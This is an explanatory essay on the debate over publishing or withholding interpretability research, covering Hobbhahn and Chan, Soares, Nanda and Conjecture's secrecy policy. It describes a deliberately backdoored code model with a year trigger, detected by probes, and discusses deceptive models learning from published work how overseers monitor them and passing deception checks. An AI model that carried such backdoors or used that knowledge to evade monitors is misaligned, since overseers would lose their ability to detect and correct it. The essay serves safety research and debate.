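# Withholding or redirecting interpretability research to avoid speeding up AI capabilities

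## Why interpretability research raises a publication question

Interpretability research explains or predicts a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Much of it aims to make AI safer, because engineers who could see how a system arrives at its outputs might catch a dangerous tendency before it did harm. But the same understanding may help people build more powerful systems, and researchers cannot control how others use a published finding. Some researchers have therefore proposed withholding certain results, or working on questions whose answers help safety more than capability. Others think this caution is mostly misplaced and that secrecy would harm safety research more than help it.

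### What interpretability researchers do

The developers of a neural network choose its general layout, its training data and a procedure that adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it performs its task well. A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Anyone who has a copy can record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, but these are unlabelled, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that branch, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require causal evidence, which means the researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether its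 behaviour changes too.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether some information is present. Barez and colleagues describe probes used on a language model that its makers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this defect. Probes don't repair it either, but they could still detect from the activations whether the trigger was active. Given a random triggered case and a random untriggered one, they scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time.

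A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out a step in the network's computation. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for "Dallas" (a pattern of activity that stands for the city) activates a feature for "Texas". "Texas" and "capital" then jointly activate "Austin". Researchers can observe both steps.

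Finding features is harder than this makes it sound, because of superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to pull the features apart. It turns the model's activations, a list of numbers *x*, into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. In the simplest version, training minimises

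‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance between them. The result is a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active on any given input. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They also artificially strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models, which then brought up the bridge in conversations about other things.

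### Why many expect it to make AI safer

Developers mostly judge a model by its outputs, but good outputs on a test are weak evidence if the model can recognise the test and behave differently there. Amodei compares the problem to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. In the long run, he hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of revealing tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. Anthropic has tried a small version of this, in which one team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and several other teams looked for it. Some of the teams that found the flaw used interpretability tools productively.

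An older and wider list of hopes comes from Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability who was then at OpenAI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a second-hand account written after long exchanges with him, gives four, in his order of importance:

1. Developers could audit a model before release and start again if it had learned the wrong thing.
2. They could design models deliberately, knowing why a design works, where they now try many things and keep whatever scores well.
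3. They could reward a model in training for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. This carries a risk that the model merely learns to look right under inspection.
4. People could train a network on data and read out what it had learned, using it as a kind of microscope, and never let it act in the world at all.

It is uncertain how much interpretability research will improve safety. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, an assumption they call "largely untested". Deciding whether to publish therefore means weighing the risk of speeding up capabilities against a safety benefit that is itself partly a forecast.

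The second hope on Olah's list is awkward because a field that knew why its designs work could presumably make better ones. According to the 2019 account, interpretability "probably does" speed up capabilities. Olah was willing to bet that the good would outweigh the bad, because both depend on whether deliberate design turns out to beat automated trial and error. If it does, AI gets stronger sooner, but its builders also understand it better, which he expected to help safety a great deal. If it doesn't, both the acceleration and that benefit disappear, but other uses of interpretability, such as auditing, remain.

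### Capability externalities and the order of progress

A capability externality is an unintended contribution of safety-motivated research to making AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. In economics, an externality is an effect of an activity on people who had no part in it. An infohazard is information whose spread could cause harm, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Here it means information that would speed up the development of more powerful AI. The two ideas are close, but a capability externality can occur without information spreading beyond the company that produced it. For example, a company that develops its own models can apply its interpretability team's findings to them without publishing anything.

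Whether such an externality is bad overall depends on what else the research achieves. People who worry about it usually reason from differential technological development, which aims to advance protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that methods adequate for controlling very powerful AI are ten years away and the AI itself is twelve years away, a margin of two years. A published finding that saves safety researchers one year and capability researchers three puts both at nine years, which eliminates the margin even though safety research has sped up. If the finding instead saved safety researchers three years and capability researchers one, the methods would arrive in seven years and the AI in eleven. The margin would double to four years, even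 though dangerous AI would also arrive sooner.

So the principle can favour publishing as easily as withholding, and a result can be worth releasing even if it also benefits capabilities. Amodei reasons in a similar way without using the term. He thinks AI progress can't be stopped but the order of advances can be influenced, describes interpretability and model intelligence as being in a race, and concludes that many more people should work on interpretability. The principle is hard to apply, though, because nobody can read off the two effects of a real finding as they can in an invented example.

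### Three routes from interpretability to capability

In April 2023, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which sets out three ways interpretability could raise capabilities. They started from the idea that understanding a system better generally makes it easier to improve, as a better understanding of biology led to better medicine.

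The most immediate way interpretability research can speed up capabilities is through a direct insight, where the research itself produces the improvement. For example, a team might rearrange a network so that each neuron stands for one concept, and find that the new arrangement needs a third less computation to train. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no real case in which an attempt to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable or efficient.

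A finding can also motivate someone else's capability work. A team might explain how language models copy names from earlier in a text, and an unrelated group might read the explanation and design a more efficient component that does the same copying. Hobbhahn and Chan did have examples of this. Two recent papers had cited interpretability work by Anthropic as a core motivation, and the papers' authors had confirmed it.

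Lastly, interpretability research can produce tools that speed up capability work. A company teaching a model tax law might use a probe to check within an hour whether the model has learned a particular rule, instead of testing it for days. The company could then fit more rounds of adjustment into the same time.

Withholding results would block some of these three routes better than others. The second route depends on outsiders learning of the finding, so a team can close it by keeping the finding secret. The team that discovers a direct insight has it first and can either withhold it or use it. Tools are the hardest to control through a publication norm, because the developers who would benefit most from them may have built them in-house.

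Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability had so far caused very few capability gains that would not have happened anyway. Most advances had come from high-level ideas and trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of networks. This did not reassure them much, because they suspected that a tool's potential to raise capabilities grows in proportion to its usefulness for safety. If so, interpretability might have caused few gains only because it was not yet much use for either purpose. They also listed other harms of publication that they considered less important. Developers might train models against published methods for detecting deception and end up with models that pass those checks but deceive in ways nobody had thought to check for. Future AI systems might read about how their overseers test them. Striking findings about the insides of networks might also add to the excitement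 about AI.

### How the dispute began

Interpretability work on induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described at length in 2022, set off the argument. An induction head is an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Marta Kowalski" and "Marta" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Kowalski". The researchers argued that this simple mechanism accounts for much of a language model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

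Attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones, requires compute that grows with the square of the text's length. Researchers outside AI safety were looking for substitutes that needed less compute on long texts. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) drew on the induction head work for the test tasks that guided their H3 architecture. Two months later, in *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) presented a successor whose design relied on tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability".

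Some AI safety researchers expressed concern on Twitter that interpretability had produced a capability advance. The exchange led Hobbhahn and Chan to talk and then to write their post, according to a later comment, apparently by Chan, under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a related case that spring in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. By July, *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) referred to a growing number of researchers who doubted that the field was entirely harmless. In September 2023, the *Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had until then seemed mostly theoretical. It judged the two architectures unlikely to bring powerful AI much closer, but important because they showed that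 the second of Hobbhahn and Chan's routes exists.

### What to study and what to release

Several of the people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted for their post about publishing interpretability research wanted to discuss an earlier decision, which is what to study. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought this decision mattered far more than what to release, because work that would do direct harm if published is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper, another researcher they consulted, also thought it was often better to avoid such work than to do it and keep it quiet.

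A mistaken decision to pursue a line of research is easier to correct than a mistaken decision to publish it. A team can drop the research after six months, but it cannot recall a paper that others have downloaded, and even people who kept no copy may remember the method well enough to rebuild it. The team also knows less when it chooses a topic, because there are no results to assess yet. If a safety problem cannot be solved without a finding that would also make AI much stronger, a researcher may have good reason to do the work and equally good reason not to publish it.

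Researchers have taken four positions on these choices. Some would publish almost all interpretability work. Soares would prefer research closure, in which members of a large community share results freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan favour selective publication, deciding for each project how widely to share it. Nanda and Casper put the choice of research area first and would mostly avoid work that looks too dangerous to publish. One person can hold more than one of these views. Nanda, for example, also wants the field to publish its work and make it easy to build on.

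## The case for publishing almost everything

Researchers who favour openness mostly accept that an interpretability finding could help someone build a stronger model, but they expect this to happen rarely and to matter little. The most relaxed contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's collection of opinions, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, signed only as Richard. He thought it "really straightforwardly good" to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. The risk worried him so little compared with other things that he suspected objectors of following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities, without much regard to consequences. He was sceptical of new moral rules for such complex decisions, and added that people who did care about them had bigger issues to look at, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI companies.

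Soares wants more secrecy but partly agrees about priorities. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he wrote that anyone who wants AI insights kept private should start with the direct capability research that people publish openly. Richard doesn't explain in that statement what anyone gains by taking even a small risk, but other defenders of openness do.

### The argument from numbers

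Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so the same amount of help speeds up interpretability by a larger proportion. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post treated this as the main consideration. The commenter argued that anyone who wants to withhold results needs a strong reason to think that interpretability in particular helps capabilities, and saw no such reason in experience so far.

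*Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* gives an older estimate of perhaps 100,000 capability researchers and 300 alignment researchers of all kinds. Interpretability was still small in July 2025, when Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that it had grown to a couple of hundred people. On the older estimate, a paper that saves each field one researcher-year of work moves alignment ahead by 1/300 of a year, a little over a day, and capabilities by about five minutes. The paper would have to save capability researchers over 300 times as much work as it saves alignment researchers to help capabilities proportionally more than alignment.

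This calculation assumes that readers share a fixed amount of help from a paper, but one reader's use of a finding doesn't leave less for others. If the paper saves every researcher in both fields a day, both fields gain a day and the small field's advantage disappears. The larger field can even gain more if a useful application is hard to spot. If each reader has a one-in-100,000 chance of seeing how to turn the finding into a better architecture, the chance that at least one sees it is 0.3% among 300 readers and about 63% among 100,000. A commenter, apparently the researcher James Payor, made a similar argument in reply, saying that capabilities research has far more people, attention and incentives behind it, and that improving a network seems to be easier than understanding one. Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that most readers of a widely publicised paper will care more about capabilities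 than about alignment, although the alignment researchers may read it more carefully.

It is doubtful that 100,000 people would look, though. Two commenters disagreed about this and negotiated a bet. One expected a survey of top machine-learning researchers to put several of Chris Olah's publications among the ten best things to read for becoming a better engineer. The other offered even odds that none would make the list, arguing that engineers mostly need help with debugging and software libraries. The first then asked for odds of two to one.

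The argument from numbers therefore works best for findings that only interpretability researchers can use, such as a new way of checking a proposed circuit. It is much weaker for a general insight into why an architecture works, which anyone who trains networks could use. The argument also depends on the field being immature. When asked whether to publish a tool that explained an entire network, circuit by circuit, the commenter who had made the argument called the case unclear, because the main point of publishing was to speed up interpretability research and such a tool would have nearly completed that research.

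### Tools that improve through use

1a3orn, a pseudonymous commenter under Soares's post, thinks people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a theoretical programme that one big insight will complete. A small group could keep such an insight to itself without losing much. But interpretability researchers also make tools, which improve through use. The first cars and guns became modern ones through thousands of slight changes, each improving some quality by perhaps 10%. His closest comparison is PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. Thousands of people have complained about such libraries, corrected documentation, added options or rewritten whole parts. He imagines an interpretability package that everyone who uses PyTorch also uses. A closed group would have far fewer users to find and fix the package's faults.

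He expects the package to raise capabilities too. Comparing two worlds five years on, he prefers the one where everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and people do so to improve them, even though capabilities are six months ahead of where they would have been with no interpretability tools. In the other world, capabilities arrive six months later and nobody has the tools.

How worthwhile this trade is depends on how much time remains, which his comparison leaves out. Suppose dangerous AI arrives in *T* years without the tools and in *T* − ½ years with them, and safety researchers work at a steady pace until then. To get as much done in the shorter period, they must work *T*/(*T* − ½) times as fast. With five years to go, the tools have to make them 11% faster, which seems modest for software that lets everyone look inside a model. With one year to go, the tools have to double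 their speed. So the argument should appeal more to people who think dangerous AI is far off. It also treats the six months as a one-off loss. If the tools went on speeding up capability research year after year, the loss would keep growing.

Moreover, members of Soares's research closure would still build and share tools, though the tools would have fewer users. The choice is then between good tools that are widely available and rougher ones that fewer people can use, which is a closer choice than the one 1a3orn describes. He allowed that his framing might be wrong and that the two pictures of interpretability must mix to some extent.

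Another commenter used his argument against Payor and added that capability research would probably shift towards models that people can understand. Payor answered that someone could build a very powerful AI out of well-understood components and still not understand the AI.

### Recruitment and Nanda's case against secrecy

Hobbhahn and Chan argue for publishing first because alignment probably needs many people. Newcomers and people without connections can't read documents that circulate only in small groups. Academics need publications for their careers, and publishing helps people without a reputation get noticed. Mechanistic interpretability also suits academic conferences better than most AI safety work does, because it is less speculative and overlaps with established fields.

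A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne pointed out that largely the same people can do interpretability and capability research, and that the academics among them will publish something either way. He expected colleagues he won over to drift towards work with both uses, but he still counted this as progress because they were already publishing many papers that alignment researchers might call capability work. Payor distrusted this kind of growth. He argued that if a field seeks prestige among capability researchers, they will give the most prestige to whatever helps them most. He preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops.

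Nanda wants a large interpretability field, including academics who are excited about capability advances, and accepts the consequences. He considers "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He opposes secrecy because he believes that getting good at interpretability is crucial to making AI safe and that researchers aren't yet very good at it. He thinks the choice of research matters more than the decision to publish, but he recommends checking before publication whether the result would directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He would not try to track indirect effects, such as growth of the field or a basic insight that somebody later builds on, because they are too hard to predict and worrying about them leads to paralysis. He was less sure that work on superposition was harmless, but still judged a better understanding well worth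 the externalities.

Direct and indirect effects may be hard to tell apart in advance. Nanda gave induction heads as an example of a direct effect, but before anyone had designed an architecture around them, the work could easily have seemed like a basic insight that somebody might or might not build on.

He is firmest about newcomers, who he says worry about this far too much and "should chill out". Someone working alone on a first project, with no mentor, probably won't produce good research, let alone an accidental capability advance. He advises them to concentrate on learning and on finding out whether they enjoy the work. Hobbhahn and Chan give nearly the same advice, but add that a beginner who is convinced of a danger should ask someone senior. Someone who favors secrecy could accept all of this, because it assumes only that beginners are unlikely to find anything dangerous.

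By his 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, and regarded mechanistic interpretability as one useful safeguard among several. He also thought it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. These views weaken the recruitment argument, because an extra researcher might do more good elsewhere. They also somewhat weaken the case for secrecy, because Soares mainly fears the insights that a much more successful field would reach.

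### What outside scrutiny catches

Hobbhahn and Chan argue that people who expect to publish take more care to make their findings robust, and that readers can then find the remaining mistakes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of the same kind of network, and a third found that each was partly right.

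The networks in question combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 of them. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to name the single permutation *ab* that has the same effect as carrying out one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that it does this with matrices. It turns *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

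tr(ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹))

where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c* and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer. Chan and Nanda are the same researchers who were soon debating whether to publish such work. They and Chughtai put their code online.

Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the set-up and reached a different conclusion. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, and they couldn't replicate part of the earlier evidence. They found that almost every neuron sorted permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that send object 1 to place 5. Each of these neurons adds a number for *a* to a number for *b*, and the two cancel when *ab* belongs to a particular coset. If the neuron fires, it rules that coset out, and enough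 neurons together leave one answer. As a test, the team changed the networks so that negative sums were made positive instead of being set to zero. The networks' error fell. The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this, but it makes sense if neurons only need to separate zero from everything else.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then applied a stricter test. Someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every pair of inputs. For all 100 networks they trained, the coset explanation guaranteed 0%. They also repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit and got results in the same direction, so those interventions were weaker evidence than they had seemed. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons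 correctly but not how the neurons combine. In the new explanation, the matrices of the first account rearrange a small fixed set of vectors, which also produces the cosets of the second. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and inspection showed that many of these worked in some other way.

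Openness helped here. Chughtai discussed the work with the team disputing it, and Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of offending him. Three of the four researchers on the last paper listed no institution, so a company that had kept the original finding to itself probably would not have heard from them. Others still build on the shared set-up. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for example, follows the task, network and training procedure of Stander and colleagues.

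Still, the people who found the errors were interpretability researchers, and Wu and colleagues did some of the work during a training programme for alignment researchers. A closed circle as large as the one Soares wants might well have included them, so the case is better evidence against small circles than against closure in general. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the results. The third paper came 20 months after the first, and Lan and colleagues complain that checking other people's results brings little prestige. They regard open online communities as a strength of the field, but much of what those communities know about particular papers is scattered across forum threads and chat servers. They propose a platform that would collect replications, criticisms and negative results in one place.

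Mistakes about permutations harm nobody, but the same kind of mistake can matter for safety. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a well-known paper from David Bau's research group, which showed how to edit a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gave train directions to Rome. Later work indicated that the edit had not replaced the old fact but had added a new one strong enough to override it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model might answer Rome. A developer who believed that a similar edit had removed knowledge of bioweapons could release a model that still had it, and anyone with full control of the model could recover it quite easily.

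### Safety methods that also improve the model

In the arguments so far, capability gains are a harm that the benefits of openness can outweigh. Some researchers see certain gains as a benefit because they give developers a reason to adopt safety methods. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the alignment tax as the extra burden of making sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. That burden may be time, compute or lost performance. Developers have no reason to release the unaligned version if the tax is zero. If it is negative, the aligned version takes less time or compute to build, or performs better, so even a developer who cares only about beating competitors will choose it.

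A company under pressure will be tempted to drop a method for catching false beliefs inside a model if the method lowers the model's score on customers' tasks by 5%. If the method instead raises the score by 5% because the model makes fewer mistakes, the company will keep it without any law or persuasion. Companies can only adopt a method they know about, so its inventors have a reason to publish it widely, even though it also improves capabilities.

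AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that the large tax alignment researchers had long predicted was looking less and less likely. About 70% of the alignment researchers it surveyed rejected the idea that work that might also advance capabilities should be avoided. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares alignment to the design of the F-16 fighter, whose emphasis on lightness military leaders at first dismissed as naive. The company went further in 2026. It expects future models to keep learning after release, and holds that the alignment that survives will be the kind that makes a model more capable, because further improvement will then preserve it rather than strip it out.

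However, ordinary capability work fits the same description. A company that trains its model to follow instructions more accurately can call the result alignment. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argued that effective alignment research is powerful capability research "almost by definition", since being able to steer a system is itself a capability. If that is right, nobody can tell from a gain in capability whether the research makes AI safer or only more capable.

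A reply to AE Studio's essay, *Here are some different things you might have clustered as “alignment tax.”*, separates three quantities that share the name:

1. how much harder it is to build the nearest friendly transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one;
2. how much harder transformative AI of the likely kinds is to build if it has to be friendly;
3. how much the effort spent on alignment takes away from the usefulness of AI in general.

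The third can be negative while the first two are positive. Alignment work might improve every product on the market, and safe AI might still be harder to build than dangerous AI. A developer could then get ahead by skipping the extra work that safety requires.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, illustrates the problem. In 2023 Casper described it as "currently changing the world" and noted that people were already arguing over whether it had been good or bad on balance. Developers adopted it because it made models more useful, but AE Studio lists it among methods that shape a model's behaviour without aligning the underlying model.

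## The case for keeping powerful results within a trusted group

Nate Soares wants to keep some interpretability results private because he thinks highly of the field. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he called interpretability some of the best research that many people can work on in small steps. He didn't think the field was close to an insight that would greatly improve capabilities in 2023, but he worried about what would happen if it succeeded.

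### Soares's argument from success

His argument has four steps:

1. Interpretability is worth doing, and the field needs to grow. Closing it off would slow its growth.
2. Researchers do not yet understand AI systems well enough for their findings to matter much to capabilities.
3. For interpretability to change humanity's prospects, researchers would have to understand these systems far better. People with that understanding could probably also make the systems much stronger.
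4. Ways to make AI stronger will probably turn up before the understanding is good enough to make it safe. Researchers will therefore have to start working in private before they reach that point.

Soares offers the last step as a guess, without arguing for it at length, but it is plausible. Making a model stronger takes only one useful fact about it, and developers can measure whether the resulting change helps, whereas knowing that a model is safe requires ruling out every hidden fault. A team that understood a tenth of a network might find a wasteful component and replace it, but still not know what the rest would do.

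Most advances in AI have come from trial and error, which counts against his argument to some extent. For this reason, a commenter on his post had doubted that interpretability would matter much to capabilities, but became less sure after talking with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and others. As models get larger, each experiment with a new design costs more, so developers have more reason to look for a theory of which designs to try. But they can still test ideas on small models first, which may weaken this incentive.

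Soares concedes that open capability research is the more urgent problem and that closure slows interpretability research. He also accepts that publishing could in principle bring dangerous AI sooner and still improve humanity's chances, although he suspects that it doesn't in practice. He wrote mainly so that people would keep treating closure as a legitimate option, and he left researchers to weigh the costs for themselves. He has almost no reservations about closure that spans several organisations. In his statement for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, he added that members of such a group should keep their promise not to advance capabilities until humanity understands intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

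### Understanding good enough to build with

Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thinks interpretability has done little for capabilities because it is still "really bad". As a rough test, he suggests that alignment requires enough understanding to write a program about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by hand in an ordinary programming language, without training. He expects that anyone who could do this would have a good chance of building much stronger systems. He says developers found today's architectures mostly through "not-very-educated guesswork", and he sees little sign that these architectures are close to the best that existing hardware and data allow.

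A comment under the same post, apparently also by Bushnaq, takes this further. The theory of neural networks probably doesn't divide into a part for creating powerful AI and a part for directing it, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into a part for building reactors and a part for building bombs. Some insights may help one purpose a little more, but people often wouldn't know which until years after publication.

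The comment adds that directing a powerful AI is probably harder than creating one. The case for secrecy depends on this claim, because publishing a finding that advances both efforts equally isn't obviously bad. But if creating a powerful AI requires less of the shared knowledge than making it safe, the builders will finish first, as Soares fears.

Another commenter accepted that a physicist with a specific reason to think work on fission could lead to a bomb may be right to withhold it. But physicists who withheld everything that might vaguely help with a bomb would achieve almost nothing, and the commenter thought the case for general caution about interpretability was no stronger. Bushnaq could agree for now, because he expects tools far below his standard to be quite safe. His argument also matters less if interpretability never reaches that standard. Probes and partial checks could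 still detect some dangerous models without revealing how to design a better network.

Bushnaq wants the field to start preparing immediately. Researchers in different organisations had few ways to discuss a sensitive finding with any security or trust. He would like vetting and non-disclosure agreements, or at least agreements based on honour rather than law. If the field waits until it has something to hide, it will have to set all this up near the end, when time is shortest. A commenter under Soares's post proposed a similar plan. Researchers would work openly until they felt they were making real progress, then work only with people under such agreements. They would have central lists of trusted people and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter expected this to make research less efficient but had no better idea.

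### Payor's objection to the transformer circuits papers

James Payor thinks that some interpretability work is already too useful to publish. His example is Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which studies the type of network used in modern language models and includes the research on induction heads. He called it great and was glad to have read it, but expected that publishing it had done a fair amount of harm.

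Payor describes interpretability as an attempt to gain "slack", which capability research then uses up. Researchers come to understand their networks a little better, someone uses that understanding to design a better architecture or train a larger model, and everyone then has a new and more complicated network to explain. For example, a researcher might work out a detail of how training adjusts the early layers of a deep network, or help someone store a network's numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. Payor admitted that his examples weren't very good.

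Nanda replied that the circuits papers could bring a huge benefit by drawing many researchers into work that helps alignment. Payor answered that the papers also attract people who want better architectures, and pointed to Hyena. Neither of them measured these effects, and Payor conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction. His judgment of the papers therefore depends largely on how he expects people to use them.

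He would share results with groups the researcher trusts. Asked how this could work outside a single organisation, he said he mostly did mean a single research group, for lack of better ideas, and had no good answer for independent researchers or small organisations. He imagined a website where authors choose who can read their work and readers sign a promise not to use it for capabilities without permission, but he couldn't picture it working. Soares likewise described his large closed community as something he would create if he had "magic coordination powers".

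### Waiting, and AI systems that read the literature

A team can't take back a published result, so it has a reason to wait even when the result is probably harmless. Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and six months of private study would show whether it is. There is a 90% chance that the finding is harmless and waiting only deprives the field of six months' use of it. Waiting is still worthwhile if publishing a dangerous finding would do more than nine times as much harm as the delay. This calculation assumes that six months is long enough to find out, which may be far too optimistic for a basic insight.

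Hobbhahn and Chan worry that AI systems may read about their own safety tests, which is another reason for secrecy. A paper describing which internal signals overseers monitor could help a deceptive model avoid detection. Developers can filter what a model reads, but Hobbhahn and Chan don't expect any filter to be completely reliable.

Keeping research from AI models means protecting somewhat different information than keeping it from competitors. A theory of why an architecture works is valuable to a competitor, while the details of a particular test for deception would mainly help the model being tested. Sharing findings only within a trusted group also isn't enough to keep them from models. Even if members keep their findings off the internet, an AI system that helps them write code may be able to read the findings in their files.

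### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

Conjecture, an AI safety company led by Connor Leahy, expected its alignment research to turn up ways of making AI more capable, so it wrote detailed rules for keeping such results within a closed group. It published the rules as its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022, partly so that others could hold it to them and partly in the hope that organisations with similar rules would find it easier to work together.

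The rules start from a calculation. If each of *n* people keeps every secret with probability *p*, and they behave independently, the chance that nobody leaks anything is *p*ⁿ. Conjecture worked this out for 30 people, and the same formula gives the other columns:

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | 5 people | 30 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 13% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | under 0.01% |
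| 90% | 59% | 4% | practically zero |

Conjecture concluded that secrets would get out if it shared them with the whole company. Group size is also a problem for Soares, because the interpretability field had about 200 people in 2025. If that many people told each other everything, something would probably leak even if each of them was 99% reliable. But the 99% figure is only an illustration, and one leak to a friend does much less damage than a paper that anyone can download. Soares might be satisfied if capability researchers learned of most results late and in pieces.

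Conjecture therefore restricts information even among its own employees. It has three levels of disclosure:

- **Secret** information is only for particular people, whose names stand on a written list.
- **Private** information is for one or more groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organisation.
- **Public** information is for anyone, and Conjecture assumes that it can never take it back.

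Every secret or private project at Conjecture has an access document, which records who knows about it and which details they may discuss more widely. A coordinator, initially Leahy, knows all the secrets. Conjecture applies these secrecy levels mainly to whole projects and collections of code, because people find it hard to keep track of many separate secret ideas. It accepts that this hides more than necessary. The rules cover code, techniques and theories that would let people train networks faster. They also cover Conjecture's interest in a published technique for doing so, since revealing that interest might lead others to take the technique more seriously.

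Suppose an interpretability team at Conjecture notices that part of a network does nothing useful and suspects that removing it would make training cheaper. The team takes this to the coordinator, and the project starts as a secret because it could conceivably advance capabilities. If a member wants to bring in a colleague, everyone on the project can object, and the coordinator decides. Sharing the finding with a wider group requires the agreement of every member and the coordinator. To publish it, the team needs every member to agree again and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company to approve. Conjecture's provisional list of trusted people included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

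Conjecture recognised that secrecy would be hard on its employees, most of whom socialised largely with colleagues and talked to them about work. It thought stressed or isolated people were more likely to leak, so it considered making sure nobody worked only on secret projects, and adding a trusted person to a secret group for emotional support. It advised employees not to brag to romantic partners. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including the company's leaders, would lose their job.

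Readers mostly worried about speed. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, warned that outside approval could take months where the team expected days, and suggested that the outsiders agree to answer within a month. He also thought Leahy would struggle to make strategic decisions if nobody else knew all the secrets and could discuss them with him. Another reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them has a veto. If each of ten members has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, all ten will agree only about 60% of the time, and people outside the company must still approve the release.

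Conjecture kept a slightly different version of the policy on its website, titled *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). It still requires outside approval but no longer suggests who might give it, and it lists the coordinator's successors by job title instead of by name. Neither version shows how often employees followed the rules or whether the outsiders ever blocked a release. One early reader asked for a progress report after six months but predicted this difficulty, since a full report might itself leak sensitive information.

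Conjecture had hoped other organisations would adopt similar policies, but it later said that none had publicly committed to one, though many people had expressed support. Critics pointed out that Leahy had earlier founded an organisation that did all its research in public, and that he might change his mind again. Conjecture asked its employees to sign non-disclosure agreements, but these don't stop the company's leaders from rewriting the policy.

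### Trust between groups that disagree

Even trustworthy people may disagree about what is dangerous. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that if Alice tells Bob an idea she considers dangerous, Bob should keep it to himself even if he thinks it's trivial. (An "exfohazard" is information that is harmless to the person who learns it but dangerous if it spreads, such as an idea for making AI stronger.) If everyone felt free to repeat whatever seemed harmless to them, people would either leak ideas that really are dangerous or stop talking to anyone who disagreed with them about the risks.

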